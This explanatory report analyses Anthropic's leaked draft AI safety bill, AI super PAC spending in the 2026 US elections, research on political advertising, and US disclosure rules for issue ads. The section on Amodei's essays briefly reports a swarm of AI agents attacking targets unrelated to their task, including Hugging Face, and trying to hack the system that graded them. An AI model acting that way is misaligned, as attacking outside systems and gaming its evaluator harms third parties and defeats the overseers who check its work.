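The document does not name its author. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), its 37 pages never mention Anthropic and list no sponsor or bill number. A header on every page marks it as confidential attorney work, and a note dates the last edit to 29 September. Rijo therefore treated it as unverified.

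Anthropic's own statements remove most of the doubt about who was responsible for the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that the text translated the Framework into legislative language and that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino also referred to "our draft language", so Anthropic was responsible for the text even if outside lawyers drafted it.

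The bill was unfinished. Its findings section was empty, it had three alternative titles, and its penalty amounts were blank or in brackets.

### What the draft would do

The draft uses the Framework's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, so the draft could cover more models. A revenue test of $500 million seems to limit the main duties to the largest companies. Those companies would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and have outside evaluators assess their models every 180 days.

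The Department of Commerce would be the regulator. To stop a model, it would have to petition a single federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives the same casualty and damage figures.

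Under the draft bill, states could no longer set their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation for AI developers. They would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and the way companies use AI. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would preempt state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's policy page lists all three as laws the company advocated.

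| Subject | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 | Draft compared with Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | More than 10²⁵ operations, with a $500 million revenue test | About equal |
| Timing of outside evaluation | "Regularly", starting within six months | Every 180 days | Slightly stronger |
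| Choice of evaluators | Proof of independence, with licensing and government ratings as options | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Weaker |
| Payment of evaluators | Government or pooled funding encouraged | Developers may pay if the fee does not depend on the result | Weaker |
| Urgent warnings from evaluators | No deadline | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment that finds an imminent risk | Stronger |
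| Security | Protection against theft, with regular testing | Security protocols that Hashim calls good | Probably equal |
| Penalties | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue | Amounts undecided | Unclear |
| Who can block a model | The agency, or a court at its request | Only a court, at the agency's request | Equal to the more cautious option |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable and imminent harm above the thresholds | Weaker |
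| State safety laws | Displaced only by a federal law as strong as the Framework | Displaced on disclosure, incidents, evaluation and suspension of models | Weaker |
| Later changes | Annual review of coverage, with a possible wider role for agency rules | No agency power to set standards for evaluators or safe models | Weaker |
| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | State common law on liability survives, according to Cimino | About equal |

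The draft's narrower grounds for blocking make a large practical difference. Under the strongest option in the Framework, an agency could stop a company from releasing more models for skipping an evaluation or hiring an unqualified evaluator. Under the draft, Commerce could presumably fine such a company, but could seek a suspension only if it showed that serious harm was imminent.

The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk Anthropic had recommended in June. But SB 53 is a transparency law, in which the definition determines what companies must plan for and disclose. A high threshold does less damage there than in a law where it determines when the government may step in.

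The draft also did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption. On a plain reading, the "strongest measures" in the Framework include an agency's power to block models directly, which the draft did not provide. Anthropic had helped pay for Public First Action's ads against preemption. Seven months after the New Jersey ad first ran, the company was privately offering Congress a bill that would override state safety laws without meeting its public terms.

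### The safety advocates' objections

The leak embarrassed Anthropic, whose reputation rested on safety. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive". Much of the anger came from people who had supported its earlier calls for regulation.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, objected to the rules for evaluators. He argued that evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits if they can certify themselves and developers pay them. Anthropic had given the same warning about evaluator shopping in the Framework. The rule that payment must not depend on results would stop the crudest corruption, but an evaluator would still know that a harsh report might lose it the next contract.

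Other critics thought the court procedure favoured developers. Judges would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so an evaluator's finding of imminent danger would not bind them. Judges would also have to consider the harm that a suspension would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell judges to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Judges would surely consider that harm anyway, since it would be the subject of the case, but only the developers' lawyers could cite an explicit instruction in the statute.

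Calvin also argued that the bill would probably make it harder for a court to block or restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. This argument is most convincing for the states, because the bill would stop their legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. The federal government would keep its other powers, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June, so the argument is less convincing there.

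Nat Purser, by then at AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies, objected that the rules could not change with the technology. If Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, she said, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

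Hashim thought the draft was worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill with four cosponsors on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill took up the part of their Great American AI Act that dealt with oversight of frontier developers. It would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, but unlike Anthropic's draft, it would set standards or licensing requirements for evaluators. Hashim preferred Anthropic's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, though. A legislator could have added those provisions to the FRONTIER Act without accepting the rest of the draft.

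### Anthropic's explanation

Cimino replied over the weekend after the leak that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. That explains why the draft left out the limits on the pace of AI development that Dario Amodei had proposed in September, but not why its rules for evaluators were weaker than those Anthropic had published in June. The spokesperson's claim that the bill represented the Framework also made the two seem much more similar than they were.

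On preemption, Cimino said that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. A company that wants a law passed has to take such views seriously. But Mowshowitz objected to opening with the compromise, because legislators would then bargain down from it. The Californian campaigner John Bennett had made much the same complaint about Common Sense Media's early concessions to OpenAI.

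Anthropic promised to change this part of the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino called the wording on preemption "not precise enough", according to Hashim, and said a new version would make clear that states kept an important role in both standards for independent evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. Both changes would answer real objections, but Cimino's description understated the problem, since the draft displaced state rules on evaluation altogether.

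He was less willing to compromise on the power to block a model, which he called substantial. He argued that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do when officials act urgently against workplace or chemical hazards. He welcomed further discussion and agreed that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm.

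Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with ordinary hazards because some mistakes with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that even under workplace safety law, Cimino's own example, officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. That is a good answer to Cimino, and the Framework had already suggested something similar for emergencies.

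Anthropic also had a self-interested reason to want strong courts. Hashim saw the draft as self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Fear of the executive was reasonable after the events of June, and an administration that could close an AI company at will might use the threat for political ends. Anthropic had already included court enforcement in the Framework as a possible safeguard, so the idea did not originate in the private draft. But fear of the executive is a much weaker explanation for having evaluators certify themselves.

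Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. Its clearest change of position came in an essay by its chief executive.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in mid-September, about two weeks before the last edit to the draft. He argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance.

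He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others.

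A weakness of Anthropic's draft bill is that it might not have covered the incident that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. He acknowledged that the agents had hurt no one and done minimal economic damage, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Commerce would have struggled to block the model behind the original attack, because the draft required it to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

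The second essay appeared at the end of November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. He asked Congress for a law with five elements:

- assessments of the risks posed by AI models
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors largely on their own
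- measures to pace development at the frontier

The speed limit might require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, but the leaked draft covered only blocking a model's release or use. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company before its release.

Amodei moved further from the draft on state law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei added that companies that comply with AI legislation should still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, one of the harshest critics of the draft, strongly agreed with both points. He still considered Anthropic's general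 approach to safety "woefully inadequate", because the company was trying to set an example for its competitors while racing them towards more powerful AI.

The essay was an outline, so it did not replace the draft. The phrase "most areas" leaves room for some preemption, and whether a state could, for instance, order a model's suspension would depend on the exact wording. Readers will need to see the next text Anthropic gives to Congress to know whether its position has changed.

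### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or capture.

Sacks's view has some support. Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on AI development that applied to every company could keep the current leaders ahead and spare them some of the cost of competing. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to slow down together. Karpf (2026) also argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not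 be trusted to police itself.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. A compulsory wait would first affect the company with the strongest model, which is Anthropic if Karpf is right about the race, and its competitors could use the time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who both run competing companies, had responded favourably to the September essay, which makes it harder to see the plan as a scheme against them. But they could also support a scheme that benefits all the leading companies at the expense of newcomers.

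The terms on liability and state law are stronger evidence against Sacks's accusation, because a company trying to shape regulation for its own protection would not normally invite stricter state laws or ask to remain open to lawsuits. Amodei also pointed out that the White House's own Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, so at least that part of the plan was not unique to Anthropic. The accusation would have fit the leaked draft better, because that draft included self-certified evaluators and limits on the states.

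Anthropic's actions are also some evidence of its sincerity. Amodei announced with the second essay that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay set Anthropic back whether or not Congress acted, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that expects stricter rules to help it for years.

Share prices cannot show why a chief executive proposed regulation. A company's shares may rise on the day of the proposal because traders expect the rules to hold back competitors, but the cause may just as well be other news or a rise in the whole market. Even if traders were right that Anthropic would profit from Amodei's plan, he could still have proposed it because he was afraid of what AI might do.

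## Election advertising in 2026 and whether it persuaded voters

Any federal rule for AI, including the one in Anthropic's draft bill, needs votes in Congress, and in 2026 the two AI networks spent heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light national rules that override state laws, and Public First Action wanted stronger safeguards. Many of their election ads never mentioned AI, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of either side's proposals.

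### How much the networks spent

Leading the Future mostly passed its money to two other super PACs, Think Big (for Democrats) and American Mission (for Republicans). Public First Action did the same with Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats) and Defending Our Values (for Republicans). The figures below come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which compiles federal filings up to 11 November.

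| Network | Super PAC | Spending for and against candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | $19.7 million |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | $16.3 million |
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy | $18.9 million |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values | $7.9 million |

Leading the Future's committees spent $36 million, and Public First Action's spent $26.8 million. But other groups also spent money for stronger regulation, including the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that some OpenAI employees supported. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts total spending for stronger regulation at $44.4 million, which would make that side the bigger spender.

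Gage's total for the industry side, $27.9 million, is probably too low. It equals PaidForPolitics's figure for spending in favour of candidates, so it seems to omit the $8.2 million that Think Big spent against Alex Bores in New York. With that money included, the two sides spent about $80 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, taken from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

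By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given much more than that, over $180 million, to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Donors had restricted some of the difference to other purposes, as Anthropic did with its gifts, and some was unspent. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

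Meta separately supported candidates for state office through its own committees. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on this effort. That figure can't be compared directly with the federal totals above, because it was a budget and those totals don't cover state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that the other networks were active in the states too.

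Traditional company PACs, which give limited sums directly to candidates, played a small part. Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's PACs each gave between $587,000 and $893,000, and Anthropic's employee-funded AnthroPAC gave $62,000.

### Ads that left out AI

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public online records, analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against midterm candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) takes examples from Google's public archive of political advertising, covering 1 January to 23 October, and uses federal filings to trace the money behind them. Koltai found that the ads often did not mention AI.

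The networks adapted their messages to each party's voters. In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that they could trust Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both committees. Public First Action's committees also took opposite attitudes to Trump in their Texas ads for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

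Leading the Future's network cared about AI policy and was willing to support a candidate of either party who might vote its way, though someone who saw both of its ads might have thought the sponsors had no principles. A super PAC that wants to win a seat will use whatever argument works best there. Distrust of AI was common in both parties, so praising a candidate's friendliness to the industry would have been a poor choice.

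Public First Action had less reason to avoid talking about AI, since most voters wanted more regulation. Its committees may have found that Trump was still a more persuasive subject, even for voters who agreed with them about AI.

Unlike the policy advertising in earlier sections, these ads gave viewers no proposal to judge. Gober's supporters may have had no opinion on preemption. If he votes for it in Congress, Leading the Future will have benefited from the ad without changing anyone's mind about AI.

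### The primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks' most expensive fight was over Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. According to PaidForPolitics, Public First Action's side spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future's side spent $8.2 million opposing him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries.

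Some of Think Big's ads attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, because the company works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. The attack was odd, since the network's affiliates had taken money from a Palantir co-founder's company. But Manhattan Democrats strongly disliked Trump's immigration policy, and few would have turned against a candidate for supporting regulation of AI companies.

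Bores, who wrote an AI safety law, came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future could claim to have kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost even though Public First Action's side outspent its opponents by almost two to one.

The result doesn't establish that the attacks worked, or that spending for a candidate is less effective than spending against one. Lasher had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for, and might have won without any AI money in the race. The attacks might have lost Bores votes while the supporting ads won him just as many. Both ad campaigns also brought Bores a great deal of press coverage. Separating these effects would have required showing the ads in some randomly chosen neighbourhoods and withholding them from others.

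### The November results

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. A few days before the election, Sledge reported in The Intercept that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He took this as a sign that they had realised how unpopular AI had become. He may be right, but primaries in safe seats are also good value, because relatively few people vote in them and the winner usually goes to Congress.

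Democrats won both houses by wide margins on 3 November. The table groups each network's best-known results by party, using the candidates Gage names.

| Network and party | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | None named |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None named | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
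| Public First Action, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | None named |
| Public First Action, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Party explains nearly all of these results. The networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida district, where Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Singer. Ricketts was the only Republican to win, and he also had almost $13.5 million in support from the cryptocurrency industry.

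Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina race than on any other competitive race. Estimates of its spending on Graham range from $2.3 million in the filings to $4.8 million in press reports. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Analysts disagree on how many competitive races the network lost. Gage counts Graham, Flint and Buckhout, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, counts only Graham.

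A network's success rate depends heavily on which races it enters. In the general election races called by mid-November, 69% of the money from Leading the Future's side backed a winner. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) gives a figure of 44% for all outside groups. But most of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same habit in cryptocurrency super PACs, which spread small sums among likely winners to reward allies and improve their win record. Candidates backed by the main crypto network won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that in twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns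 and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of that was crypto money, so these totals are weak evidence of how the AI super PACs did.

Two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, opposed six and five candidates respectively, and all of them lost. Gage rightly warns that most of these candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. The national swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat opposed by the Guardrails Alliance, but one race is not enough evidence to credit the group's ads.

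A win rate is weak evidence of how well advertising worked in such a year. On the scorecard, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races spent $345.1 million in contests with a called result, and 3% of that money backed winners. Its Democratic counterpart spent $281.5 million, all of it on winners.

### Did AI decide votes?

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had contributed to the Democratic victory. Hashim argued that AI had not decided people's votes, apart from in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed their victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) thought people had not voted on AI alone,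 but that it was related to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered to voters, probably mostly because they asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Buchanan's figure seems to come from asking people what mattered most, while NBC's respondents could call any number of issues a major factor. NBC also asked about data centres, which many people associate with their electricity bills.

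When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). People can want strict regulation and still choose a candidate because of prices or the president.

The clearest evidence on AI itself comes from local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted.

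That agreement suggests why data centres may not have moved many votes between the parties. An issue that angers both parties' supporters helps a candidate only if voters think the opponent is worse on it. Democrats tried to create that impression with ads against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Andrews's nickname for Graham had the same purpose. But Democrats won so widely, including in races where AI hardly came up, that Hashim's view is more convincing.

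The local votes were also discouraging for Build American AI, which had announced its data centre campaign about two months earlier. Almost 20 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, one of the three states the campaign targeted. The group was mainly trying to influence state legislatures. Its ads may have softened opinion slightly, but they did not come close to changing the result.

### What experiments show about advertising

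Election results can't show what effect an ad had, because campaigns choose where to advertise for reasons connected to the likely outcome. Researchers avoid this problem by running experiments in which they choose at random who sees the ad. Political scientists have run many of these experiments, mostly on candidate ads, and have generally found small effects.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential election on about 34,000 people, repeating the experiment 59 times during the campaign. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, and for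 Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Most people already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so ads for an unknown candidate might have a larger effect. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments, many of which tested canvassing, telephone calls or mail. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't rely on a party label.

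This supports the AI networks' decision to spend mostly on primaries. It also means advertising had a real chance to influence the Bores race, though nobody can say how much it did. Advertising would have had a similar chance to influence the vote on OpenAI's California measure, had it reached the ballot.

In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let researchers randomly choose where and when it would run about $2 million of television and radio ads. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011) found that the television ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect faded within about a week. An ad in February about a bill that Congress might consider in June would need to be repeated to still have an effect by then, or to persuade viewers to act at once. The New Jersey campaign against preemption took the second approach.

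Money can also help a campaign find out which of its ads work. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) studied 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some ads were more persuasive than others, but the usual theories were little help in predicting which. A well-funded network can therefore gain an advantage by testing many ads and paying to broadcast the most persuasive, which may have nothing to do with AI.

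Ads about issues have a better chance of persuading people than ads about famous candidates, because people often know less about the issues. In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Goldberg and colleagues ran a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts and surveyed 1,600 people. The videos raised Republicans' understanding of the existence, causes and harms of climate change by several percentage points. The survey measured beliefs about climate change, not support for a particular law.

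None of these experiments tested an ad about AI regulation. But they suggest that it would be much easier for a group such as Public First Action to make people somewhat more worried about AI scams, which many already feared, than for Build American AI to make them like data centres.

Public distrust makes it harder for AI companies to persuade voters. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic also found little trust in AI companies in a later survey. This distrust gives the companies a reason to advertise under another name. By autumn 2026, 70% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center.

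Explaining the benefits of AI may not be enough to change this. Buchanan told focus groups that data centres supported services such as satellite navigation and Netflix. Some participants said those services already worked well, so more data centres were unnecessary. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Deterring legislators

A super PAC can influence policy without persuading voters if legislators fear what it might do to them. White argues that the crypto PACs get much of their power in Congress this way. According to Sledge, Leading the Future is one of a group of super PACs that copied the crypto industry's method of collecting a very large fund, spending it against a few candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) also describes the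 AI money as partly a means of punishing lawmakers who push state rules.

The threat of ad spending can influence legislators even if the ads persuade few voters. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill can't be sure why Bores lost, but knows that his opponents spent $8.2 million against him, more than most House candidates could raise to respond. A cautious legislator might drop or soften the bill even if the super PAC spends nothing in that district.

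By spending $15 million, Public First Action sent legislators the opposite message, that sponsors of AI rules would have wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents. That message may have mattered more than any votes the spending won for Bores. Several of the group's other candidates went on to win, including Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Legislators who look at the whole year have less reason to expect that supporting AI regulation will end their careers.

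Researchers can rarely measure deterrence, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. They have better evidence that legislators respond to pressure from constituents. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) studied a Michigan campaign for an anti-bullying bill that randomly chose which of the state's 148 legislators would receive calls from voters. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The effect was much larger than most ads have on voters, but state legislators hear from few constituents, and no powerful industry opposes anti-bullying laws.

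The Michigan result suggests that the grassroots lobbying both AI networks attempted may work. An ad that changes hardly any opinions may still be worthwhile if it gets a few hundred people who already agree to call the right office. The result gives less reason to expect Build American AI's long list of supporters to have an effect unless those supporters also call.

Hashim expected members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its losses in November. He predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass an AI bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. If he is right, the elections will have changed AI policy a great deal, mainly because Democrats won rather than because of AI advertising.

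Leading the Future promised to continue, saying that "2028 will show who actually cares". It has $20 million left, more than twice what it spent against Bores, so it can afford to make the same threat again.

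## What sponsors must disclose in the United States and the European Union

Federal law requires the AI super PACs to report what they spent on the 2026 elections, so anyone can look it up. Much less information is public about advertising on a bill. Suppose a frontier developer spends $5 million over three months asking Americans to support an AI bill in Congress: $3 million on television, $1.5 million on online ads and $500,000 on newspaper space, production and consultants. It could run the ads in its own name or give the money to a 501(c)(4) group that runs them.

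### Lobbying reports

The main federal lobbying law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A company with its own lobbyists must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. It must then file a public report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report lists the company's total lobbying costs, the bills and subjects its lobbyists worked on, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted.

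Almost none of the $5 million would have to appear in that total, just as Anthropic's reports did not include its gifts to Public First Action. The statutory text in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* excludes anything communicated through radio, television or another mass medium. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a company lobbying for a new road hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place ads urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan but not the media fees. By the same reasoning, the AI developer might report a few hundred thousand dollars for consultants whose work its lobbyists also used.

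The Act also lets companies report under the tax code's definition of lobbying, which includes appeals to the public. The law firm Wiley notes in *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots Grasstops and Public Affairs Campaigns* that spending on such appeals then counts even if the ad has no explicit call to action. The developer would report a single figure combining the whole $5 million with lobbyists' pay and state lobbying. Two companies with identical campaigns could report totals almost $5 million apart. A box on the form shows which definition a company used, so readers can check whether companies' totals are comparable.

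A 501(c)(4) group that only buys ads does not have to register, however much it spends (Congressional Research Service, 2008). If the group also employs lobbyists, it must register, but it has to name a developer as an "affiliated organization" only if the developer gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the group's lobbying and takes an active part in planning or supervising it. The House guidance treats "merely donating" as passive, so a developer that paid for the ads but took no part in planning or supervising the lobbying would not have to be named.

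### Tax returns

A company can deduct the cost of advertising its products from its taxable income, but not the cost of trying to influence the public on legislation. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, losing the deduction would cost a profitable developer $1.05 million on a $5 million campaign. The public would not learn this from the developer's tax return, which is confidential.

Treasury rules generally do allow companies to deduct goodwill advertising that keeps their name before the public or presents their views on general economic and social subjects. Companies therefore have a tax reason, as well as any political one, to leave legislation out of their ads.

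The 501(c)(4) group's annual return is public, but it can be filed long after the ads run. A group that uses the calendar year and takes the usual extension could run the ads in January 2026 and file in November 2027, when Congress might already have passed or dropped the bill. The return would list the amount of each large gift but not the donor's name, which is how American Edge's anonymous $34 million became public. Since 2020 the tax agency has not routinely collected the names either, and the groups have only had to keep them in their own records.

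### Television and its public files

US federal law requires broadcasters to identify on air whoever paid for an ad. That would normally be the developer in the first version of the campaign and only the group in the second.

Stations must also keep a public file on ads about any "political matter of national importance". The FCC's *Revisions to Political Programming and Record-Keeping Rules* (2022) sets out what goes into the file, under a law Congress passed in 2002. (The FCC is the federal broadcasting regulator.) For an ad about a bill, the entry must include:

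- the issue the ad refers to
- the price of the airtime, and when the ad ran
- the buyer's name, with a contact person's address and telephone number
- the buyer's chief executives or the members of its board or executive committee

The disclosure rules cover bills already pending in Congress, according to the National Law Review. Stations must post the information online immediately, unless circumstances are unusual, and keep it for two years. The same rules apply to cable and satellite operators that sell advertising time in their own programming.

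These files are the best public record of the imaginary campaign, because they show prices and dates while Congress is still considering the bill. But each station keeps its own files, so a researcher would have to add up many entries to reach the $3 million total. The entries for the group's ads would name its directors, who might be political consultants, but not its donors.

Canal Partners Media, a company that buys political airtime, told the FCC that broadcasters regularly refused to comply with the rules for keeping the files. The agency declined to settle the matter in its 2022 order and said that specific allegations belonged in its complaints process. It judges stations by whether they made a reasonable effort in good faith, which leaves them some room to decide that an ad isn't about a national issue.

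### Election law

The rules on electioneering communications would apply if the television ads named a member of Congress shortly before that member's primary or general election. The sponsor would then have to report to the FEC within 24 hours of spending more than $10,000 on such ads.

A developer could still avoid disclosure by paying for the ads through a nonprofit group. Under an FEC rule, a nonprofit corporation has to name only donors who gave for the purpose of furthering electioneering communications. The group would not have to name a developer that gave $5 million for "public education on AI," even if it spent every dollar on such ads.

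When a group gives to a super PAC, the contribution appears in the super PAC's filings. Koltai used these filings to trace $24.3 million from Public First Action to its three affiliated super PACs, but not back to the donors behind the money.

The FEC also has too few commissioners to enforce its rules. It needs four to act and was down to two in October, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). By December it had gone 19 months without a quorum, its longest stretch in half a century. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that dozens of complaints will probably be dismissed.

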